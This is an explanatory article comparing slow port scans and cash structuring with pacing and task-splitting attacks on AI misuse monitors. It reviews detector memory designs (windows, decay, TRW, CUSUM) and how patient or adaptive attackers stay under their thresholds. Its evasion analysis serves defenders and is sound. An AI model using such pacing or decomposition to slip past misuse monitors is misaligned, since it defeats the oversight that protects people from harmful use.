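# What slow port scans and cash structuring teach about pacing attacks on AI misuse monitors

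## How detectors remember: windows, thresholds and decay

In a pacing attack, someone tries to evade an automated detector by spreading harmful activity over time, so that the detector's count or score stays below the threshold that triggers an alarm. The method threatens any detector that uses quantities to assess behaviour, such as connection attempts per minute, cash per day or suspicion per conversation. AI companies now run such detectors, called misuse monitors, on chatbot traffic. These are separate from the AI model, and they check users' messages and the model's answers and flag harmful use. Network security and banking faced the same problem decades earlier.

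A network intruder usually begins by finding out which machines answer and which of their services accept connections. *Threshold Verification Technique for Network Intrusion Detection System* divides this information-gathering into fast and slow attacks. An intruder who tries hundreds of services in a minute stands out, but a slow scan probes only once in a while, and each probe, taken alone, could pass for a mistyped address.

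For cash, the quantity measured is money. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes a man who sells his truck for $15,000 and deposits the cash in two halves on the same day, hoping to avoid the report. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even when the money was obtained legally.

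The chatbot case is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations, in part by giving it small tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reported that Cisco's security researchers had since found task splitting in attackers' own prompt logs. At its peak, the espionage campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. Splitting a task and slowing it down are therefore separate techniques, and an attacker may use either alone.

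*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) precisely defines the chatbot version of the problem, and the definition fits port scans and cash structuring almost as well. Every message scores below the per-message threshold, but the conversation as a whole is harmful, and a score that takes earlier messages into account could cross a threshold of its own. The evidence is only in the accumulated record, so what a detector can catch depends on what it keeps of that record and for how long.

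### Three kinds of memory

Researchers who study data streams (data that keep arriving and can't be stored in full) have standard names for the options. *Clustering memes in social media streams* (2014) lists the landmark window (a permanent total), the sliding window (a window of recent data) and the damped window (a decaying score).

A permanent total gives equal weight to everything since the start. The sum is a single number and takes almost no space to store, but storing the events behind it soon becomes impractical on a fast stream. More seriously, equal weighting makes sense only in an unchanging world, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out, but people change jobs, projects and habits.

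A window counts recent events and drops the rest. *Flattened Exponential Histogram for Sliding Window Queries over Data Streams* (2019) separates windows that hold the last N events from windows that hold the last N units of time. The single day over which American banks must add up a customer's cash is a window of time. Every event in the window has the same weight, so when an old burst of activity passes out of it, the count drops abruptly although nothing new has happened. The detector also has to store every event in the window so that it can subtract each one when it leaves.

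A decaying score has no such edge. At each step the detector multiplies the old score by a factor d, somewhere between 0 and 1, and adds the new evidence:

S(t) = d × S(t−1) + x(t)

Here S(t) is the score after message t, and x(t) is the suspicion that message t contributes by itself. With d = 0.9, a message keeps 90% of its weight after one step, 81% after two and about 35% after ten, and the weight never quite reaches zero. The weights (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) add up to 1/(1 − d), which is 10, and Prati and de Faria use this figure as the memory horizon. A score with d = 0.9 therefore has roughly the capacity of a ten-message window, but messages fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once.

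The formula adds scores, so it can register persistence. Averaging them would work badly here. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that if every message in a conversation has the same score, any weighted average of those scores equals that score, however long the conversation runs. Twenty mildly suspicious messages with equal scores would therefore have the same average as one.

Computer security has used decaying scores since at least the early 1990s, when the research institute SRI International built NIDES, an intrusion detector that compared each user's recent behaviour with their long-term habits and raised an alert when the two diverged. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) explains why the system used decay instead of a window. Decay replaced a stored list of past values with one multiplication and one addition. There was also no natural boundary between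 past and current behaviour, so any window length would have been arbitrary. Finally, Javitz and Valdes wanted older behaviour to count for gradually less, which a window does not do.

A designer who uses decay must also choose whether the score decays per event (per message, in a chatbot) or per hour of real time. When a user goes quiet, a time-based score falls, while an event-based score stays the same until the next message. Stabile and Zimuel (2026) argue in *DMF* for counting messages. They are writing about a chat assistant's working memory, not a misuse monitor, but the example applies to both. If a user stops for an hour and then resumes, time-based decay has erased part of the record although no new information has come in.

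NIDES used both clock-based and event-based decay. Three of its measures tracked the volume of activity, and these decayed by the clock because a burst can only be defined relative to time. All the others decayed by the number of logged events, which kept a user's profile continuous over nights and weekends. Javitz and Valdes separated the measures this way after earlier versions, which mixed volume with content, could not distinguish a little highly suspicious activity from a lot of ordinary activity.

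### Why defenders let evidence fade

If pacing attacks exploit forgetting, the obvious remedy is to forget nothing. A small calculation shows what is wrong with that.

Suppose a detector adds 0.05 of suspicion for every message from an innocent user, say a nurse who often asks about drug doses. The 0.05 is noise of the sort that any imperfect detector produces. If the detector keeps a permanent total, the nurse reaches 5 after 100 messages and 50 after 1,000, so the total ends up measuring how much somebody uses the service. A user who keeps going will eventually cross any threshold, and raising it only delays this.

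With a decay factor of d = 0.9, the nurse's score levels off at 0.5. With each new message, it then loses a tenth of its value (0.05) and gains 0.05, so it stays at 0.5 whether there are 100 messages or 100,000. The same decay also lets a persistent low-level offender escape detection, because their score levels off too.

Decay can also limit how much defenders have to store. Mishra and colleagues recommend it for stale evidence in very long sessions, where a record of everything the model has disclosed could otherwise grow without limit.

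### How to tell a good detector from a bad one

Four measures recur in the research on detectors, and each leaves something out.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Corll reports results for a scoring program that searches conversations for tell-tale phrases. On the test set, the program flagged 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 innocent conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.20%.

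Those numbers are respectable, but they depend on the test data. Nearly one in five of the program's 655 flags fell on an innocent user, even though the false-alarm rate was barely above 1%. About one conversation in eighteen in Corll's test was an attack. Attacks are presumably rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the flags there would be mistaken. The recall figure holds only for the kind of attack in the test. Corll assembled nearly all of the 588 attacks from a stock of known attack phrases, and recall was zero on two other collections of attacks that phrase-matching cannot recognise.

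A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret unless it states a unit, such as per event or per day. Javitz and Valdes distinguished the share of a normal user's logged events that exceed the threshold from the chance that a normal user triggers the alarm at least once in an average day. The daily figure, multiplied by the number of users, roughly predicts how much time a security officer will waste on false leads. Rates defined in different units can differ greatly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies monitors that check a language model's output for the moment it starts making things up, and that can raise an alarm at every token (a word or piece of a word). A typical text in the study has about 120 tokens, so the monitor has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of texts, it can raise one on only about one token in 10,000. A misuse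 monitor that recalculates its score after every message has the same problem in long conversations.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on where the threshold is set, which makes detectors easy to compare. But a useless detector can also score well. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a published collection of test conversations, and found that in their version every harmful conversation had three user messages and every innocent one had a single message. A program that only counted messages would score 1.0 on it. So would a permanent total that grew with each message, which is the same detector that fails in the nurse example.

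Detection delay is the time, or the number of messages, between the start of the harmful activity and the alarm. For a monitor meant to step in before damage occurs, this delay may matter most, but AUROC does not measure it. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared when each of nine defences raised its alarm with when the chatbot first gave in to an attacker, counting the gap in messages. The five defences that judged each message separately were all late on average, on all three test collections. Of these five, BingoGuard had a better AUROC than GuardReasoner on the largest collection (0.752 against 0.726), but its alarm came 0.45 messages late on average, compared with 0.18 for GuardReasoner.

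For a given detector, recall, false alarms and delay all depend on the threshold, so they can't be set independently. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent users, but some attacks then take longer to reach it and others never do. Lowering it has the opposite effects.

This trade-off has a mathematical limit. Itkin explains that a detector that must rarely raise false alarms needs more evidence before it raises any alarm, and each observation provides only a limited amount. The shortest achievable average delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. For Itkin's data, that minimum is about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens, and making false alarms a hundred times rarer would double it. Real detectors are much slower. At the same false alarm rate, Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third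 of the total. Counting the misses, the delay was between 56 and 66 tokens.

A better detector can improve on every measure at once, because the trade-off holds only when the quality of the evidence stays fixed. Still, the trade-off tends to reappear among the best systems. Yan and colleagues' detector gave the earliest warnings in their comparison, on average more than one message before the chatbot's lapse. TARS, a rival method that retrains the chatbot itself, warned later and raised fewer false alarms on all three collections.

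The length of a detector's memory involves the same trade-off. Mishra and colleagues note that a trend measured over a window of messages cannot show up properly until the window is full, so a longer window means a later alarm. A very short memory reacts at once, but it also reacts to every stray signal. Javitz and Valdes described memory length as a half-life, the number of events after which old evidence counts for half. It should be long enough to keep the measure stable and false alarms few, but short enough to react quickly to an intrusion. They hoped to automate the choice one day, but in 1994 they offered security officers rules of thumb.

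## Slow port scans and detectors that count recent events

A computer on a network offers each of its services, such as a website or remote login, at a numbered port, and every address has 65,536 possible port numbers. A port scan looks for ports that accept connections by sending connection requests and noting the replies. A machine normally accepts the request if the port is open and sends back a reset if it is closed, as Ring, Landes and Hotho (2018) explain in *Detection of slow port scans in flow-based network traffic*. No reply suggests a firewall or an address that no machine is using.

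According to Lee, Roedel and Silenok in *Detection and Characterization of Port Scan Attacks*, the replies to a port scan map the network and can help identify the operating system. A vertical scan tries many ports on one machine, while a horizontal scan tries one port on many machines, usually because the attacker knows of a flaw in the service behind that port.

Scanners reveal themselves through failed connections, because they don't yet know which machines and services exist. Ordinary software gets its addresses from a link, a directory or a settings file, so it mostly connects to things that exist. Sharma (2026), in *How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It*, argues that intruders are easiest to catch during the search phase, because they can encrypt an attack but can't avoid searching first.

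### More than N probes within M seconds

Early intrusion detectors identified port scans by their speed. *Practical Automated Detection of Stealthy Portscans* (Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, 2002) gives the usual rule as more than N distinct probes within M seconds from a single source. Counting only distinct probes helps exclude ordinary browsing, since thirty connections to one web server all go to the same port. To apply the rule, a detector has to store the machines and ports that each source has tried in the last M seconds.

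M was small because of those lists. Lee and colleagues note that designers severely limited the window to keep the stored data manageable. If a network receives 1,000 connection attempts a second, a one-minute window covers 60,000 of them and a one-week window covers about 600 million.

With a short window, the rule limits only how fast a source can scan. A source that stays under N in every window never sets off the alarm, even if it eventually tries every port on the network. In *Re: slow scans?*, a reply on a security mailing list, Hoagland (2003) agreed with a questioner that the rule was "pretty useless" against slow scans.

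Another member of the list, Johannes Ullrich, doubted that the problem mattered, since an attacker could scan quickly from a throwaway machine and not care who noticed. Hoagland replied with cases in which an attacker would care. An attacker may hold an unpublished flaw and want to keep the port number secret, or may want to hide an interest in one particular machine. A scan from inside an organisation also attracts more attention than one from outside. Hoagland added that defenders should take a slow scan more seriously than a fast one because it takes the attacker more time. But some scans are slow only from the defender's side, because a program that works through the whole internet in scattered order reaches any single network only now and then.

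Defenders could lengthen the window or lower N, but both changes would also flag innocent machines, whose occasional failures add up like the nurse's messages. Sharma gives the example of a heavy user of BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, whose machine looks just like a scanner because it tries to contact hundreds of computers that have long since gone offline. A handbook for Snort, a free intrusion detector, warned that tuning Snort's scan detector of the time to catch slow scans could make it produce too many false alarms to be usable, according to Safari Books Online's *IDS Strategy*.

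### Spice: keep the odd packets longer

Staniford and colleagues proposed a different design, called Spice (Stealthy Probing and Intrusion Correlation Engine), which discards packets based on both their age and how unusual they are, rather than on age alone.

The system first learns what is normal on the network it protects by recording how likely different events are, such as a connection to the mail port of a particular machine. These records describe only that network. A request for a web page, for example, is routine at a web server but strange at a printer.

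Next, it scores each new packet by how improbable the records make it. A standard way to turn a probability into a score is to take its negative logarithm:

A(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the share of past traffic that looked like packet x. A kind of packet that makes up half of all traffic scores 1, one that makes up 1/1,024 of it scores 10, and one that makes up a millionth scores about 20. The score does not depend on when the same source last sent a packet, so a longer pause between probes does not make any of them look more normal.

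Spice then uses the score to decide how long to keep the packet. It soon drops ordinary packets and keeps unusual ones longer. If one packet in 500 is unusual enough to keep, the memory that would hold a minute of all traffic can hold more than eight hours of unusual traffic.

Finally, Spice groups the packets it has kept into scans. One odd packet may be a typing mistake, but that probably doesn't explain a dozen from the same source to the same port on different machines. Staniford and colleagues wrote rules of thumb, based on real scans, for judging whether packets belong together. They then searched for the best grouping with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a rough solution and keeps mostly those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre answer.

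All this would be too slow to run on every packet. Hoagland explained that the company therefore split the work between two programs. Spade, the fast one, scored each packet and passed only a small percentage to Spice, which could then spend more time on them.

Spice was a good idea, but the evidence that it worked is thin. Staniford and colleagues predicted that it would catch every scan that existing techniques caught, and many stealthy ones, with a manageable number of false alarms. A year later, Hoagland called their paper a little out of date because Spice had since been implemented and tried out. Hoagland reported that the team had found a setting that caught stealthy scans without too many false alarms, but gave no recall or false-alarm rate, and the company was by then selling the product.

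A small independent trial supports the principle. *Paranoid port-scan detection* (Mahadik, 2002) presents an add-on for Snort that used Spade's scores to mark connections to rarely used ports, then watched the sources of those connections for far longer than other sources. To save more memory, it removed fast scanners from the slow list once Snort had caught them. On a network of roughly 600 machines, Mahadik saw only two types of false alarm, both from legitimate file-transfer or mail traffic. Every slow horizontal scan the add-on reported was malicious, but nobody knew how many slow scans had taken place, so the trial could not measure recall. Mahadik had also switched off Snort's other detection rules, and warned that the method needs a network whose services stay fairly stable.

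When storage is limited and most events are innocent, a detector should keep evidence according to how suspicious it is, not only how recent it is. Some AI monitors do this by keeping a buffer of the most suspicious prompts. The method fails when a harmful event looks ordinary, because the event gets a low score and is discarded as quickly as an innocent one. *README.sfportscan* (Roelker, Norton and Hewlett, 2004), the manual for a later Snort scan detector, gives the example of a sweep for web servers across a large group of web servers, which produces few failed connections. Any detector that relies on failures or oddness could miss such a sweep.

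### Keep a short record of everything

The other approach stores a brief summary of every connection for somebody to search later, so the detector does not have to select in advance what will matter.

The usual summary is a flow record. According to Ring and colleagues, it contains the two addresses, the two port numbers, the protocol, the start time, the duration, and the numbers of packets and bytes. It also includes the control signals that opened or closed the connection. It leaves out the content, which makes it much smaller than the traffic itself and less intrusive. This omission does little to hinder finding scans, because the destination address and port are part of what defines a flow, so each port that a scanner tries leaves its own record.

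An analyst with stored records can choose the length of the window after the traffic arrives, searching one day and then a month, and can look for a pattern that nobody knew about when the connections took place. Lee and colleagues searched two stored traces from February 2001, each about a week long, and counted 17,558 scans. They did not need to raise alarms in real time, so they could use a longer window than detectors of the period. They still matched the window to the behavior of common scanning tools, so the total may leave out the slowest scanners. The data also contained almost no legitimate traffic, so the study could not show how many innocent users a longer window would flag.

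In *Implementation and Testing of an open source NDR solution*, Amoretti (2025) scanned a laboratory machine watched by two free monitors, Suricata, which raises alarms when traffic matches a rule, and Zeek, which mainly writes logs. A fast scan set off several Suricata alarms. A slow scan set off none, but Zeek recorded it in its connection log. Amoretti concluded that analysts can still uncover such scans afterwards. That is true, but here the person searching the log had also carried out the scan. An analyst with no reason to suspect a scan would have had to find the same entries among those for all the other traffic.

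The warning also comes late, because a three-week scan forms a clear pattern in the log only after many of the probes have arrived, and by then the attacker has many of the results. Defenders may still have time to act, since scanning usually comes before the break-in. If not, investigators can still use the log to work out how the intruder chose a target.

Ring and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by having a program check flow records almost as they arrive. For each source and each short stretch of time, it counts signs of unfamiliarity with the network, such as connections to internal addresses that do not exist or to services that no machine offers. It also counts how many stretches in a row contained any such sign. The researchers reasoned that only a scanner would look suspicious for long, though a badly configured computer might do so briefly. This second count provides a long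 memory with very little storage, since it reduces a source's recent history to a single number.

They tested it on two weeks of traffic from a simulated office with about 20 user computers and 40 scans. The best version, a classifier trained on one week and tested on the other, found all 40 scans and raised no false alarms. TRW-SYN, an older method that weighs failed connections against successful ones, found 23 scans and raised 9,180 false alarms with its published settings. Tuning cut the false alarms to 196, but the method then found only 21 scans. Another trained classifier, which had no information about which machines and services existed, also found all 40 but raised 28 false alarms. Knowledge of the network seems to have helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

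A perfect score on simulated traffic is encouraging, but real office networks are messier, and their lists of machines and services go out of date. The scans were also not very slow. Only 13 of the 40 used the slowest of three timings, and even those sent several probes in each time window the program summarised. The experiment did not test scans spread over weeks.

### What network monitors do now

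More than twenty years after Spice, the standard products still count events in a window. *Thresholding Keywords*, in Suricata's current manual, shows how to write a rule that defines a scan as a number of distinct ports within a number of seconds, almost word for word the 2002 definition. Suricata keeps these counts in a table of limited size, so memory is still a constraint.

Snort's 2004 scan detector looks for refused connections, and its manual says that the highest of three sensitivity settings will catch "some slow scans" but is very sensitive to busy machines. Cisco now sells firewalls built on Snort, and its *Pre-defined sensitivity levels for portscan detection* describes the same compromise. The lowest setting uses a short window and may miss slow scans, while the highest uses a much longer window, triggers at lower counts, and may raise the most false alarms. Cisco's counter goes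 up whenever a packet's port differs from the previous packet's port, so a program that switches back and forth among a few ports can look like a scan of many. This method needs to store only the last port, whereas counting distinct ports would require storing all of them.

IBM's *Scan policies* gives mainframe customers separate rules for fast scans, which usually take minutes, and slow scans, which take many hours. Each rule has its own threshold and time window, so a single window doesn't have to cover both types, but a scan slower than the slow rule allows for will still go unnoticed.

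Zeek's basic scan detector, Simple Scan, counts a source's failed connections and deletes the record once the source has been quiet for a set time. Sharma, who is on Zeek's leadership team, says that a patient scanner's record is deleted between probes. A longer timeout would catch more of these scanners but would also require more storage and produce more false alarms. Counting each source separately also misses scans divided among many source addresses, however long the timeout.

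Sharma goes further than Spice and prefers to judge a connection by whether it makes sense for someone who already knows the network. No legitimate user has a reason to contact an address that has never been in use, so even one attempt is informative. Simple Scan already lowers its threshold for sources that contact such addresses. scan-NG, a more ambitious Zeek package, also checks which machines offer which services and has detection tuned for slow sources. Timing can also be evidence of a slow scan, since a source that probes at regular intervals day and night for a week is almost certainly automated. Sharma does not report how many slow scans any of these methods catch.

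Few independent tests exist that could settle that. *Multi Dimensional Quality Evaluation of Open Source IDS IPS Tools* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, found no structured independent comparison of Zeek, Snort and Suricata across several aspects of quality. Earlier studies had looked at only one aspect, left out one of the three tools, or used outdated traffic. Researchers who measure scanning also depend on the products' definitions. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), a study of unsolicited internet traffic, identifies scans with a time-window rule derived from Zeek. It uses overlapping windows because a fixed boundary can cut one scan into pieces. Even so, a scan too slow for the window will not appear in the statistics.

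Traffic has also changed in a way that makes Spice's method of saving memory less effective. Spice keeps only suspicious events, which saves space when they are rare. Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *immUNITY*, examined 15 minutes of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone in December 2024 and found that 71% of the 13.7 million flows belonged to scans. Most of those flows were only one or two packets long, so scans made up just 17% of the packets. A detector that kept every suspicious flow would still have to keep most of the flows in this sample.

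Their system, immUNITY, therefore identifies harmless connections as early as possible and lets them through without further checks, which leaves more capacity for studying the rest. The fast network switch that does the first sorting has less than 7 megabytes of usable memory in each processing unit, so a slower device with 32 gigabytes keeps the detailed records. In a test on five minutes of traffic from a New York data centre, immUNITY correctly identified 99% of the scanning addresses.

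Five minutes is too short to contain a complete slow scan. The test's labels would also miss slow scanners, because Wei and colleagues used Zeek to decide which sources were scanners, and Zeek labels a source a scanner only after enough failed connections. In the Japanese traffic, another 3.3 million flows, nearly a quarter of the total, were incomplete connections that did not meet this requirement. The traffic from any slow scanners would have been among these flows, and the test would have counted it as benign.

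## Adding up evidence instead of counting events

A detector that counts failed connections has to discard old ones eventually, because innocent users have failures too. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) instead weighed each source's failures against its successes. They first searched connection logs from two research laboratories for a number of failures that would separate scanners from other visitors. No number worked well, partly because scanners ran at very different speeds. The proportion of failures worked much better. Most sources not identified as hostile had reached either all of the machines they tried or none of them.

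A proportion also doesn't depend on how fast events happen. A scanner that guesses addresses at random will miss on about the same share of its guesses whether it makes one a week or a thousand a second.

### The Threshold Random Walk

Jung and colleagues' detector, the Threshold Random Walk (TRW), tests whether a source is a scanner or an ordinary user. Each time the source tries a machine it has not tried before, TRW updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is an ordinary user. The ratio starts at 1.

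Suppose that ordinary users succeed in 80% of their attempts and scanners in 20%. Scanners then fail four times as often as ordinary users and succeed a quarter as often, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. The ratio rises and falls until it reaches an upper threshold, where TRW raises an alarm, or a lower one, where TRW clears the source.

The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed sequential tests of this kind in the 1940s, showed how to set both thresholds from the error rates the user will accept. For a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the lower one is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so four in a row trigger an alarm, while four successes in a row clear the source.

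A series of results reaches the upper threshold, and sets off the alarm, only if it is at least 99 times as likely from a scanner as from an ordinary user. Scanners must therefore set off the alarm at least 99 times as often as ordinary users. Since at most 100% of scanners can be flagged, TRW can flag at most 1/99 of ordinary users, or about 1.01%. That limit holds however many attempts a source makes before the verdict. Unlike the permanent total in the nurse example, the ratio isn't pushed towards the alarm by heavy innocent use, because the source's successes keep pulling it down.

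With these success rates, TRW needs 5.4 attempts on average to catch a scanner. If 40% of a scanner's guesses succeeded, it would need 11.8, because each result would provide less evidence about who was guessing. When one of the two explanations is exactly right, Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, warns that when the truth lies between the two, the test may take longer than an ordinary test that fixes the number of observations in advance.

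Jung and colleagues replayed a day of traffic from each laboratory through TRW and two older detectors, Snort's and Bro's. Snort's detector counted contacts in a time window. Bro, an earlier version of Zeek, counted the machines a source had contacted, for some services only when the connection failed. The larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, received 15.6 million connections that day from about 191,000 sources. In the results below, the known scanners are sources that Bro had flagged at the time, and the suspects are other sources whose attempts failed on more than 80% of the machines they tried.

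| Detector | Known scanners caught (of 121) | Suspects caught (of 692) | Innocent sources flagged (of 2,811) | Average machines a known scanner reached before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRW | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 16.8 |

TRW's recall over both groups was 96%, compared with 15% for Bro and 13% for Snort. At the smaller site, the International Computer Science Institute, TRW had a recall of 99% and no false alarms, while Bro and Snort each had a recall of 3%.

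These recall figures overstate TRW's advantage over Bro. Jung and colleagues called their argument "nearly circular", because they had picked out the suspects by their failed connections, which TRW also measures. Bro scored low because the suspects all came from sources it had not flagged. The known scanners make a fairer comparison. Both systems caught all of them, but TRW needed about a fifth as many contacts.

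The evidence has a bigger gap for slow scans. Jung and colleagues left out every source that had contacted fewer than four machines, because TRW can't classify a source from so few. At Berkeley this cut the suspects from 54,921 to 692. A scanner that tried one machine that day and another the following week would have been left out. The test showed that TRW needs few attempts, but it used only one day of traffic, so it could not measure how well TRW handles attempts that are days apart.

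With its higher recall, TRW flagged nearly 14,000 sources at Berkeley in a day, including worms (programs that spread from computer to computer, often by scanning), while Bro flagged 122. This created a practical problem because the laboratory blocked scanners automatically, and its blocking system could not handle thousands of new entries a day.

### CUSUM and the problem of a good record

TRW gives each source one verdict and then stops testing it. That makes sense for an unfamiliar computer that is either scanning or not, but a harmless computer can start scanning when a worm infects it. Leaving the test running wouldn't solve this, because months of successful connections would drive the ratio so low that the worm could make many failed attempts before the ratio recovered.

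In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (2004), Schechter, Jung and Berger solved the problem by never letting the ratio fall below 1. A computer with a long record of successes then needs no more failures to raise an alarm than one that has just joined the network. They proved that this rule raises an alarm exactly when a more laborious method would, one that starts a new test after every connection and reads the results backwards from the latest. The rule needs only one stored number for the score.

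Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the floor of 1 into a floor of 0. The result is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + evidence − allowance)

Here G(t) is the score after observation t, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. At each observation, the detector subtracts an allowance for the suspicion that innocent activity normally produces. Itkin sets this allowance halfway between the average evidence from innocent activity and the average from harmful activity. The worm detector doesn't need a separate allowance, because successful connections already count as negative evidence.

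Under CUSUM with an allowance of 0.1, the nurse who adds 0.05 of suspicion with each message stays at a score of zero. An offender who adds 0.2 per message gains 0.1 each time and reaches a threshold of 5 after 50 messages. Under decay with d = 0.9, the same offender's score would level off at 2 and never reach 5. CUSUM can therefore accumulate weak evidence until it reaches the threshold, provided that the evidence exceeds the allowance on average. An offender who stays below the allowance will have a score much like the nurse's.

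Many factories use a simpler test for quality control, the Shewhart chart, which compares each measurement with a limit and ignores earlier ones. Page's test, CUSUM, uses the earlier ones too. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with random numbers that averaged 0 up to the 500th and 0.1 after it, a shift far too small to see among numbers that typically vary by 1 in either direction. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold half as high, it would have reacted sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

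CUSUM is popular partly because mathematicians have proved that nothing beats it, in a specific sense. Fix the average number of observations between false alarms, and call it γ. Then measure each test by its worst-case average delay, where the change comes at the least convenient moment and after the least helpful earlier data. Lorden showed that as γ grows, no test has a meaningfully shorter delay than CUSUM. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened this from an approximate result to an exact one. For large γ, the delay is roughly:

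delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the data are before and after the change, and equals the average evidence each observation supplies once the change has happened. If a source's failure rate jumps from 20% to 80%, D is 0.83, and a detector that allows one false alarm per 10,000 attempts needs about 11 attempts to detect the change. If the rate rises from 20% to 30%, D is 0.028 and the delay grows to about 330 attempts. CUSUM is still the best possible test in the second case, but a scanner would learn a lot in 330 attempts.

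The proof assumes that observations are independent, that they follow one fixed pattern before the change and another after it, and that the designer knows both patterns. Real data often break these assumptions. When Itkin fitted simple bell curves to signals from a language model's output, the resulting CUSUM took 41 tokens to detect a hallucination, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

An attacker can also choose the second pattern. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) analyse an attacker who knows the limit on false alarms and adapts to it. The standard formula for detection delay assumes that the attacker's behaviour does not depend on that limit. The 2025 paper found that the formula stops holding when the attacker adapts, and that there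 is a trade-off between stealth and impact. CUSUM's guarantee on detection speed therefore applies to a given kind of misconduct, and an attacker willing to do less harm at each step can delay detection.

The method worked well against worms that did not adapt. Schechter and colleagues combined theirs with a limit on new connections and tested it on two traffic recordings from an internet provider, each with more than 400 active computers. It caught 11 of the 12 worms. An earlier defence called the virus throttle, which judges computers by how fast they contact new machines, caught 5. The clearest difference was on a slow web scanner, which the new method stopped after 10 new contacts and the throttle after 526. The throttle was slightly quicker on a fast worm.

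The new method had better recall but also raised more alarms. Of its 34 alarms, 17 were for file-sharing programs and 6 were plain mistakes. Three of the mistakes involved mail traffic, probably from servers retrying messages they had failed to deliver. The other three seem to have come from an outage on another network. Schechter and colleagues had already set a false-alarm target 200 times stricter than TRW's, because their test in effect restarts with every new contact and so has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

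### Forgiveness through time or good behaviour

When a CUSUM score returns to zero, earlier events no longer affect it. A source that once came close to the threshold now has the same score as one that never raised any suspicion. This reset happens because enough innocent evidence has arrived, whereas a time window drops events simply because they are old. That difference holds only if the detector subtracts the allowance once per event. If it subtracts the allowance once per hour, a source can clear its score by doing nothing.

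*Distributed Evasive Scan Techniques and Countermeasures* (Kang, Caballero and Song, 2007) classifies scan detectors by their amnesty policy, meaning how they forgive past events. Timeout-based detectors let old events expire. Snort's window gives every event the same lifetime, while Spice keeps more unusual packets longer. Detectors based on positive rewards, such as TRW, lower a source's score when it does something normal. A few detectors, including Bro's original one, offered no amnesty and so had the weakness of a permanent total.

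An attacker can exploit each kind of forgiveness, by waiting out a timeout or by earning rewards for apparently good behaviour. Recall and detection delay don't capture these weaknesses well, because researchers usually measure them on attackers who are not trying to avoid that particular detector. Kang and colleagues therefore proposed measuring what an attacker needs to scan a whole network without detection, in both time and the number of source addresses used up.

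A slow scan is less useful because its results go out of date as computers change addresses, leave the network or get replaced. An attacker looking for machines with a newly announced flaw has to finish before administrators install the patch. Attackers also need more addresses if the network blocks each scanner it detects, because they have to continue from somewhere else. An attacker with plenty of time can get past a timeout-based detector from a single address, but one with a deadline has to divide the scan among many.

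By these measures TRW was weaker than its recall suggested. Kang and colleagues calculated that attackers who coordinated their addresses would need far fewer of them to scan a network protected only by TRW than attackers who didn't. They proposed running TRW alongside a time-window detector and blocking any source that either one flagged. Scanning slowly doesn't lower a TRW score, and normal behaviour, which does lower it, doesn't reduce the count in a time window, so an attacker has to evade both detectors at once.

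Kang and colleagues calculated that the number of addresses an attacker needed against the combined detector rose in proportion to the size of the network, even if the attacker adapted to both halves. Attackers with more time still needed fewer addresses, so the combination made patient scanning harder without stopping it. These figures come from formulas and simulations that assume the machines in use are spread evenly across the network. The researchers acknowledged that a site would have to maintain two systems and handle the false alarms of both.

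Their other countermeasure makes the scan less useful by having the network send false replies for unused addresses and closed ports, so everything appears open. The attacker can't tell which discoveries are real, but the defender can, and TRW still counts attempts on unused addresses as failures. In the analysis, coordinated attackers then needed about twice as many addresses as attackers who didn't coordinate. This defence doesn't depend on the length of the detector's memory, and a site can combine it with any detector.

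A monitor can also give too much credit for good behaviour. The connection limit in the worm study gave each computer credits, which it spent on contacting new machines and earned back when the contacts succeeded. Schechter and colleagues saw that innocent web crawling could build up a large balance, which a worm could later spend on scanning. They therefore made any balance above a basic level shrink every second.

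### When innocent connections fail

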